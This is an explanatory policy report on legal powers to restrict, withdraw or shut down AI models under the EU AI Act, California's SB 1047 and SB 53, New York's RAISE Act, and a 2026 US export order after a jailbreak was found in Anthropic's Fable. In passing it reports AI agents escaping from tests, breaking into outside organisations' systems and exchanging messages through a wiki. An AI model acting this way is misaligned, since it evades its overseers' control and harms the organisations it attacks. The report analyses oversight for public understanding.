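| | Ordinary request | Urgent request | Interim measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the power | Article 93 of the AI Act | Article 93, with the urgency exception | Article 5(3) of the procedural rules |
| Apparent breach needed | Depends on how one reads Article 93 | Depends on how one reads Article 93 | Yes |
| Hearing | At least ten working days before | As soon as possible afterwards | Probably as soon as possible afterwards, if there is no time before |
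| Available after a fining case opens | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine for refusing | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The last row shows a weakness of interim measures. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but it does not mention interim measures under the procedural rules. A provider that ignored an interim measure could therefore argue that the Commission had no power to fine it. The Commission could reduce this risk by also citing Article 93 in the decision ordering the interim measure.

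### A dangerous model whose provider broke no rule

The Commission can use Article 5(3) only when there are signs of an infringement as well as a risk of serious damage. It therefore cannot use it against a dangerous model whose provider appears to have complied with the AI Act.

This may not matter much for the most capable models. A serious danger in a model with systemic risk often suggests that the provider has breached one of its safety duties under Article 55. If Marlin has systemic risk and a single phrase makes it write working attacks on hospitals, the Commission could plausibly find a prima facie failure to reduce the risk. The provider would reply that it had tested the model properly and that no test finds everything. The Commission might not have to settle that argument on a first examination.

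The Commission has more difficulty acting against less capable models, because their providers have no general duty to make them safe. Suppose a small medical model gives dangerous advice about drug doses, but its provider has published every required document. The Commission cannot order an interim measure because there is no apparent breach. If the provider had not published its training summary, there would be a breach, but it would be unrelated to the danger. Article 5(3) doesn't expressly require the breach and the danger to be connected, but a court probably would, since a measure unrelated to the breach would be hard to call proportionate.

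There is a similar gap for older models until the transition period ends in August 2027.

In all these cases, the Commission would have to rely on an urgent request under Article 93. That works only if the article allows withdrawal without a breach, which is unsettled. If it does, an urgent request would be the more useful route in an emergency.

### Did the Commission have the power to adopt Article 5(3)?

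An implementing regulation, which the Commission adopts under a law passed by the European Parliament and the Council, can fill in the details of that law but cannot amend or add to it. CCIA Europe argues that Article 5(3) breaks this rule, because the AI Act and the market surveillance regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems. Uuk disagrees and argues that Article 5(3) clarifies the Commission's ability to act swiftly on a serious risk. He relies on the precautionary principle, which allows EU authorities to act before the science is certain, and points out that faults in a model can spread quickly to the products built on it.

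The precautionary principle is a good reason to want a power to order a model off the market before fining proceedings begin, but it can't create that power if the law doesn't provide it. The Commission's regulation cites two provisions of the AI Act as its basis, one on arrangements for evaluations and the other on arrangements and safeguards for fining proceedings. Such an order does not fit easily under either, and none of the regulation's six recitals explains Article 5(3).

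The Commission's better argument is that Article 5(3) creates no new power. Article 93 already lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and Article 94 already lets it skip the prior hearing in urgent cases. On this reading, Article 5(3) only describes one way of using an existing power and adds a condition that protects providers. The argument supports an order to restrict or withdraw Marlin, but it is weaker for an order to add a safety filter, because Article 93 requires an evaluation first.

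The Commission might also be able to act faster under the AI Act if a court applied the reasoning of *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's power to end infringements might otherwise become ineffective, because the damage could be done before it reached a final decision. The measures had to be urgent, temporary and no wider than necessary, and companies had to keep their procedural rights.

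But the EU's legislators have since written the power to order interim measures into several laws, including the 2003 regulation on competition cases and the Digital Services Act. They did not include it in the AI Act's articles on models, and a court might conclude that they left it out on purpose.

No court has ruled on Article 5(3), and the clearest published arguments about it come from an industry association and a campaigning nonprofit. An interim order that only restricts or withdraws a model seems more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that requires something else. Challenging an order in the EU courts does not automatically suspend it, but the provider can ask the court to suspend it while the case continues.

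### Interim measures in other fields

The Commission has seldom ordered interim measures in competition cases. In July 2001 it ordered IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicine sales, to let competitors license its system for dividing Germany into sales areas. The president of what is now the EU's General Court provisionally suspended the order the next month. The Commission did not use the power again until October 2019, when it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying certain exclusivity terms in its contracts with customers. That order came 16 weeks after the Commission opened the case.

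Part of the reason is that competition law sets a high standard, requiring the Commission to show a risk of "serious and irreparable" damage to competition. Article 5(3) requires only serious damage, which is closer to the Digital Services Act's test of a risk of serious damage to a service's users. The competition regulation and the Digital Services Act require interim measures to last for a specified period. Article 5(3) doesn't, although the Commission would be wise to set an end date, given *Camera Care*.

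The Commission can get results much faster by threatening to act, as it did in a case under the Digital Services Act. In April 2024 TikTok was running a programme on its TikTok Lite app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos. The Commission was concerned that the programme was addictive and that TikTok had launched it without assessing the risks. On 22 April it opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the programme by interim order. TikTok suspended the programme voluntarily two days later, so the Commission never had to adopt the order. In August the Commission made TikTok's commitment to withdraw the programme permanently legally binding.

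Marlin's maker might react in the same way if the Commission threatened to suspend a minor feature. It would probably fight much harder over Marlin itself, which brings in half its revenue, so the Broadcom case may be a better guide to how long a contested order would take. But 16 weeks would be very slow for a model already helping people attack hospitals. In both cases, legislators had also clearly given the Commission an interim power, but a model provider could use the doubts about Article 5(3) to resist.

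### What the Commission did from August to December 2026

The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into outside organisations' systems. The Commission took its first formal step in the week of 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that it had sent information requests to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked the companies how they protect their models from theft by humans or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor their models' use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

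Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission was already in close contact with some. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) cites a report that most of the requests went to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Informal contact can be quicker than a formal request, but Article 101 does not provide for a fine if a company answers incompletely in conversation.

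On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki to exchange messages. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An EU body therefore had access to leading models within weeks of the powers taking effect, though nothing indicates that the tests were a formal evaluation under Article 92.

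The Commission first publicly linked a possible recall to specific incidents on 11 September, when a journalist asked its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, about OpenAI's agents. KIberblick quotes him as answering that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He also told the companies to get their advanced models under control. His warning, made at a press briefing, had no legal effect, and he did not name a model that the Commission planned to recall.

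In October the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Euronews had reported on the inquiries by 14 October. Just over seven weeks later, on 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

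The information stage alone has therefore lasted more than twice as long as the three weeks in the Marlin example. If a formal case opens in December, it will come about five months after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thinks the Commission's working methods do not suit fast changes and that its enforcement of the Act is "not on the level" he would like.

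The criticism has some force, but these cases are a poor test of how fast the Commission could withdraw a model. The incidents happened during testing, which the AI Act may exempt, so the Commission first has to answer an unusually difficult legal question. It also had no clear reason to stop European customers from using the companies' released models while it investigated what had happened in the laboratories. A dangerous fault in a model on sale would be a better test, but no such case has yet led to a publicly announced measure.

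If the investigations planned for December are proceedings for a fine, opening them would also prevent the Commission from ordering interim measures over the same conduct. That probably matters little for past incidents. The Commission could still make an urgent request under Article 93 if either company's model became dangerous.

### How many people do the work?

Reports of the AI Office's staffing vary, partly because they count different things. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people on 28 July. Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In late September the New York Times, as summarised in Uuk's newsletter, counted about 40 people in the office's AI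 safety unit, well short of the 74 that the evaluation unit would have had if all 38 had joined it at once. Some of the 38 may have gone to other units or not yet started, or the Associated Press may have been describing much the same team as Stan.

A unit of about 40 people can probably handle one urgent case. A few lawyers and engineers could make a prima facie finding about Marlin by reproducing the odd phrase, reading the company's test records and drafting a decision. The unit would have more trouble running several full evaluations at once while also reading incident reports and answers to information requests. The Commission can hire outside experts for the technical work, but its own staff still have to choose them, judge their findings and defend the result in court.

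Tips from insiders could save time, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. If an engineer at Marlin's maker reported that managers had known about the phrase since March, the Commission could learn in an afternoon what might take weeks to obtain through an information request.

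## What shutdown capability would California's SB 1047 have required?

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to stop them promptly. No official could have ordered a stop directly, though California's attorney general could have asked a court for one when suing over a breach of the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the laws that California and New York have since passed contain no shutdown duty.

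### Which models the duty covered

The duty would have applied to developers of a "covered model". The enrolled text, which both houses passed and sent to the governor, defined this until 2027 as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The developer would have estimated the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. Fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would also have created a covered model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the numbers of operations, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

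These thresholds were high for their time. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at a tenth as many operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify. The shutdown duty would therefore have applied mainly to models that nobody had yet trained.

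### What a full shutdown would have stopped

A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, any covered model that a developer controlled, and every "covered model derivative" that a developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tunes too small to count as new covered models.

If the maker of Marlin, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, had spent $200 million on computing power to train it, SB 1047 would have required the company to have a way to stop the chatbot, the API, the copies its own staff used and any training still under way.

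It is less clear whether Marlin's maker would control the copy on a reseller's machines, because the company cannot access that copy directly and the bill did not define control. A court might have decided that a contractual right to have the copy switched off amounts to control. A cautious developer would have put such a right in its contracts before training began.

The enrolled text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a hospital that spent $5,000 on fine-tuning Marlin would not have made a derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the committee's June draft had no cost condition in that provision. A court would probably have avoided that result. The bill called for liberal interpretation, and the hospital's version might have qualified anyway as a copy combined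 with other software.

The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", but it set no deadline. Shutting down a hosted model within a few hours seems achievable, and a shutdown that took a week would probably not have counted as prompt. Developers would have needed this capability before training began because they had to be able to stop training too.

A developer carrying out a shutdown would also have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defined this as assets, systems and networks whose loss would badly damage security, the economy, public health or safety in California. If hospitals relied on Marlin to sort emergency calls, for example, its maker might have shut down the public chatbot at once and given the hospitals a few hours to switch to another system. The choice would have been harder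 if attackers were using Marlin against those same hospitals. The bill set no rule for weighing one danger against the other, so the developer would have had to decide.

### A second off switch at the data centre

SB 1047 would also have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to have a shutdown capability. The bill defined a cluster as machines joined by a data-centre network of over 100 gigabits per second, able in theory to perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second and suitable for training AI. At that minimum computing speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

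When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computers for. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years. It would have needed the ability to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models under the customer's control.

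This would have been another way to stop a model if its developer refused to, or if someone had stolen the weights and was running them on rented machines. But the duty would have applied only when a customer used enough computing power to *train* a covered model, and running a copy takes far less. A criminal running a downloaded copy of Marlin on a few rented servers would have stayed below the threshold.

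The penalties for operators were also small. A first violation could cost up to $50,000 and later ones up to $100,000 each, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The risk of losing customers or its reputation would probably have mattered more to a large cloud company than these fines.

### When could a court have compelled a stop?

The bill would have let the developer decide first when to carry out a full shutdown. Before training, the developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail the conditions for a shutdown. It would also have had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request.

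The developer would also have had to implement the protocol as written, which could have turned its own promises into legal duties. If Marlin's maker had promised to shut the model down whenever it wrote working attacks on hospitals and no filter stopped it within a day, breaking that promise would have violated the bill. This would have given companies a reason to write vague conditions. They could also have changed the protocol, if they published any material change within 30 days.

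The closest thing in SB 1047 to a duty to withdraw a model was a bar on deployment. The bill would have barred developers from using a covered model, or making it available to the public, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity.

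The prohibition probably applied after release as well as before, since a company that keeps its API open is still making the model available. It was narrower than a full shutdown because the developer could have kept training and testing the model privately. Earlier drafts would have barred a developer from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained, but the committee's June amendments removed that rule.

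To compel a shutdown, the attorney general would have had to sue over a violation and persuade a court to grant an injunction. The bill listed injunctions among the available remedies, along with any other relief the court considered appropriate. The table shows how this would apply to Marlin.

| Situation | Could a court have ordered a stop? |
|---|---|
| The odd phrase creates an unreasonable risk of $500 million in damage to hospitals, and the company keeps selling Marlin | Yes, because the company is breaching the bar on deployment |
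| The company's own condition for a shutdown has arisen, and it carries on | Probably, because it is not following its protocol |
| The company never built a way to shut Marlin down, but no danger has appeared | The court could order it to build one, and perhaps to stop until it had |
| Marlin gives some users poor medical advice | No, unless the company has also breached one of its duties |
| Marlin is dangerous but cost $40 million to train | No, because it is not a covered model |

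A judge can grant temporary orders before a trial, so an urgent case might not have taken months. But the attorney general would have needed evidence, and the bill gave the state no equivalent of the EU AI Office's power to test a model. For evidence, the state would have depended on the company's incident reports, its protocol, the annual outside audits due from 2026, and whistleblowers.

The attorney general could also have sought a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For Marlin, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat. These penalties would have applied only if the violation had harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that failed to build an off switch without causing such harm or threat might therefore have faced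 an injunction but no penalty.

### How the definition shrank

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, as California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, defined a full shutdown much more broadly. It meant stopping a covered model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Since "a person" could be anyone, a developer that published its model's weights would seemingly have needed a way to stop copies on other people's computers.

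On 5 June the California Legislature replaced "a person" with the original developer and operators of computing clusters. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. This wording describes an open licence, which anyone can accept without asking.

The Assembly committee rewrote the definition again two weeks later. Its version had three parts and covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. The part on covered models still did not mention control, but the same draft counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so copies outside the developer's control were already excluded.

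By 22 August the California Legislature had added "controlled by a developer" to that part too, as well as the duty to consider critical infrastructure. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, and the Senate passed it the next day.

The February and early June versions expressly let a court order a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights. The enrolled bill mentioned neither and relied on courts' general power to grant injunctions. A court could probably still have ordered a shutdown, but with less indication that the legislature wanted one. But the injunction power itself became broader, because the earlier versions allowed injunctions and deletion orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat, and the enrolled bill dropped that condition for injunctions.

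### Did the change answer open-weight developers?

Supporters of open models worried that only closed models could meet the shutdown requirement, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. In an objection that appears in the committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for later uses they could not control. The Chamber also thought the exclusion for open licences was hard to interpret and too narrow.

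Wiener replied that the bill focused on well-resourced developers of the largest models and left start-ups free to innovate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded more directly to the complaint about shutdown. Under its amendments, a developer could build a shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, and downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

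The amendment did answer the objection to the shutdown requirement itself. Marlin's developer could have published the weights with no way to disable them later, and its full shutdown would have left every downloaded copy running.

The complaint about liability was harder to settle. The Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that the 3 July version would still make large open models hard to develop or use in California, because it required developers to prevent dangerous modifications by others. The enrolled bill reduced this requirement to reasonable care. It also excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. But the bar on deployment still covered derivatives, even those the developer did not control.

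Suppose Marlin's maker tested the model before publishing the weights and found that anyone could remove its safeguards with an afternoon of fine-tuning. The maker would not have needed the ability to stop the resulting copies, but the bar might have prevented it from publishing the weights. The committee had doubted whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety after others fine-tuned it, noting that OpenAI reported changes in its models' behaviour after fine-tuning on only 50 to 100 examples.

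Open-weight developers were therefore right that the bill still constrained them, although by August their complaint was really about the bar on deployment. That bar seems defensible because a developer cannot get released weights back, so its last chance to prevent misuse is before it publishes them. Removing the bar as well would have left the most dangerous open models almost unconstrained by the bill.

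A company that downloaded Marlin and fine-tuned it on a very large scale could also have become a developer under the bill. It would then have needed its own shutdown capability for the new model. Few customers would have spent enough on fine-tuning to become developers.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

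Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and he accepted that the state might need to act without Congress. But he wanted the rules to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do and to adapt as the technology changed.

Newsom's veto message does not mention the shutdown duty. The duty was publicly known, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) listed it among the bill's requirements. Newsom may have had no strong view on it, or he may have seen no need to discuss it once he had decided to reject the bill's whole approach.

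Newsom's criticism of the thresholds applies indirectly to the shutdown duty. SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability for an expensive model that only helped people write emails, but not for a small model built specifically to attack hospitals. The thresholds were probably not his only reason for the veto, since a year later he signed a law that also covers only models trained with at least about 10²⁶ operations but requires much less of their developers.

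### What California's SB 53 kept

That law was SB 53, another Wiener bill, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties under SB 53. Certain developers must publish a framework for managing risks, publish a report before offering a new model to others, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services both assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. None of these duties bars a company from releasing a dangerous model or requires a shutdown capability. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* also states that SB 53 has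 no kill-switch requirement.

SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents, while SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. Many of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the reporting duty covers all frontier developers. Civil penalties go up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50.

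SB 53 keeps a much weaker version of SB 1047's protocol. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and may not make materially false statements about whether it has done so. If Marlin's maker had promised in its framework to withdraw a model in certain circumstances, it could face a penalty for breaking that promise. But the law does not require it to promise a shutdown.

### What New York's RAISE Act kept

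New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was initially closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 required safety protocols before release and barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not require a shutdown capability. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

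Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but lowered the fines, and the final act does not require outside audits. The amendments also appear to have removed the bar on deployment. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027.

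The dispute over open weights had a small effect on New York's RAISE Act. Under Governor Hochul's terms for approving the act, a developer reporting an incident that involves a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of what it knows (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). This concession is practical because a developer might first learn of a dangerous fine-tune from the news.

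New York will also have a new office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the act. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* reports that this office and the attorney general will be able to enforce certain duties against large developers. The office could learn of a dangerous fault in Marlin within three days, sooner than California's 15-day deadline would usually require. But neither state's law gives officials who receive such a report a specific power to order the model offline. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would create that power.

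## What happened when governments ordered AI models offline?

Companies have mostly complied within hours or days, but only one government order has cut off users' access to a model worldwide. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. Most users regained access after about 18 days. Earlier actions against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok each restricted a service in one country, while the model behind it kept running elsewhere.

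### Four days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

On 11 June Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the US government that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, in Fable. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), in Fortune, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else and then spoke to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the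 White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The table lists the events in order, in US Eastern time. The time of the letter comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the other times on 12 June come from Axios, and the partial relief comes from Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

| Date and time | Event |
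|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon tells officials about the jailbreak |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to pull Fable (an official's account) |
| Friday 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down (an Anthropic source's account) |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
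| Friday 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| Friday 26 June | The department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos |
| Tuesday 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The shutdown was complete a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Fable had been on sale for less than four days and then stayed offline for about five times as long.

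### Did Anthropic have 90 minutes?

Several accounts mention a 90-minute deadline but disagree about when it began. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by a law firm that represented a customer suing the government, treats it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. That doesn't fit the other evidence. Ninety minutes from 5:21 pm would have ended at 6:51 pm, about three hours before users lost access. The letter's main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, contains no such deadline and required a licence from that moment "until further notice".

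Axios and Fortune both place the deadline before the letter. If the call came at 1 pm, the 90 minutes ended at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter. This version seems more likely, though the claim that there was a deadline comes from people on Anthropic's side.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the White House imposed export controls. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official described the controls as a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" the company to work with them. A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the company was given only a deadline, with no details of the threat. Parts of both accounts may be true, since officials could have made requests in the morning and issued an ultimatum at 1 pm, but the accounts contradict each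 other on whether the government gave Anthropic a chance to act voluntarily.

In any case, the phone call probably had no legal force. Anthropic's legal duty began with the letter, which allowed no time to comply.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The first part covered everyone outside the United States, including Americans abroad. The second covered people inside the country who were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents. This second part relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

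Suppose Marlin's maker received the same order. It could block most foreign internet addresses within minutes, but it could not tell apart requests from an American student and a German student who share a flat in Boston. Checking passports would not be enough, because the order would allow Germans with green cards to use Marlin but not those on student visas. For a business customer, Marlin's maker would need to know the citizenship or immigration status of every employee using a shared account.

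Anthropic had to comply at once and could not reliably check each user's nationality as requests came in, so it cut off everyone. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that this could keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem from accessing the model.

The relief of 26 June avoided the difficulty by allowing approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos. Anthropic then only had to check which organisation an account belonged to. If the original order had included a list of approved organisations, those that used Mythos to defend their networks might not have lost access to it for two weeks.

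### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, so the government's account comes mostly from officials speaking to reporters and from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks says that a serious flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused either to fix it or to stop selling the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at the company. A senior official accused it of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

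Officials had also worried about who was using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked it to. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

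Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. On 12 June, it said the jailbreak had turned up a small number of minor software flaws that people already knew about and that other public models could find. On 30 June, it reported the more serious finding that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic had given the same task to at least eight other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

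Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this jailbreak. Its comparison with other models is specific, and the government has published nothing to contradict it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but the same result from so many weaker models is hard to dismiss.

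The government more reasonably worried about what else might get past the safeguards. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and even a harmless result can reveal a flaw in those safeguards. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that a company that calls its product a munition should expect a government to believe it. The concern justified urgent testing, but it is harder to see why it justified a worldwide shutdown before anyone had finished the tests.

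Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as denying that it was "based on a phone call" and attributing it to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The weakness of Fable's original safeguards had apparently prompted the order, but Anthropic reports that researchers from that centre tested those safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

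### The two provisions behind the letter

BIS administers US export controls on civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. It normally sets these controls in public rules, but it can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

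Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay written after Bloomberg published the letter, identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited.

One is section 744.22 of the export regulations (15 CFR 744.22), which restricts exports that could serve foreign military intelligence. It lets BIS require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The end users are intelligence bodies of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. The end uses are developing, making, operating or repairing military equipment for those bodies.

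The order went far beyond military-intelligence bodies such as the GRU. It also cut off people with no connection to them, such as a nurse in Manchester who asks Fable to summarise an article. The government could answer that the rule covers diversion as well as direct use, and that a Russian officer can easily open an account through someone in another country. That might justify controls on customers in many countries, but it is a weaker justification for barring every foreigner, especially as the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

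Section 744.22 also carries a "presumption of denial", which means BIS expects to refuse applications. The letter included instructions for applying for a licence, but Anthropic had little reason to expect one. Access eventually returned because Lutnick removed the licence requirement.

The other provision is 50 USC 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As reproduced by LegalFix, it requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of emerging technology identified under an earlier subsection. The Secretary can do this with "interim controls", such as telling a company that it now needs an export licence, which closely matches an is-informed letter. But the identification process must include a public comment period, as the text on FindLaw shows, and the department held no public consultation on Fable or Mythos before the letter.

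The wording seems to require that a technology be identified before an interim control is imposed, though the department could reasonably argue, on practical grounds, that such a control is useful only if it can come before a slow consultation. Kessler told the House that is-informed letters do not need the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That does not explain how the two models came to count as identified technology.

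### Is using a model remotely an export?

Export controls apply only if a company exports something. When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the model's weights stay on a server, which sends back only text. Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as access to a capability without possession of the technology. The strength of the government's case depends on who is using the model.

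The government's case was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls, and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that access to them is probably a release of technology. Letting a French engineer in San Francisco handle the weights could therefore be a deemed export to France.

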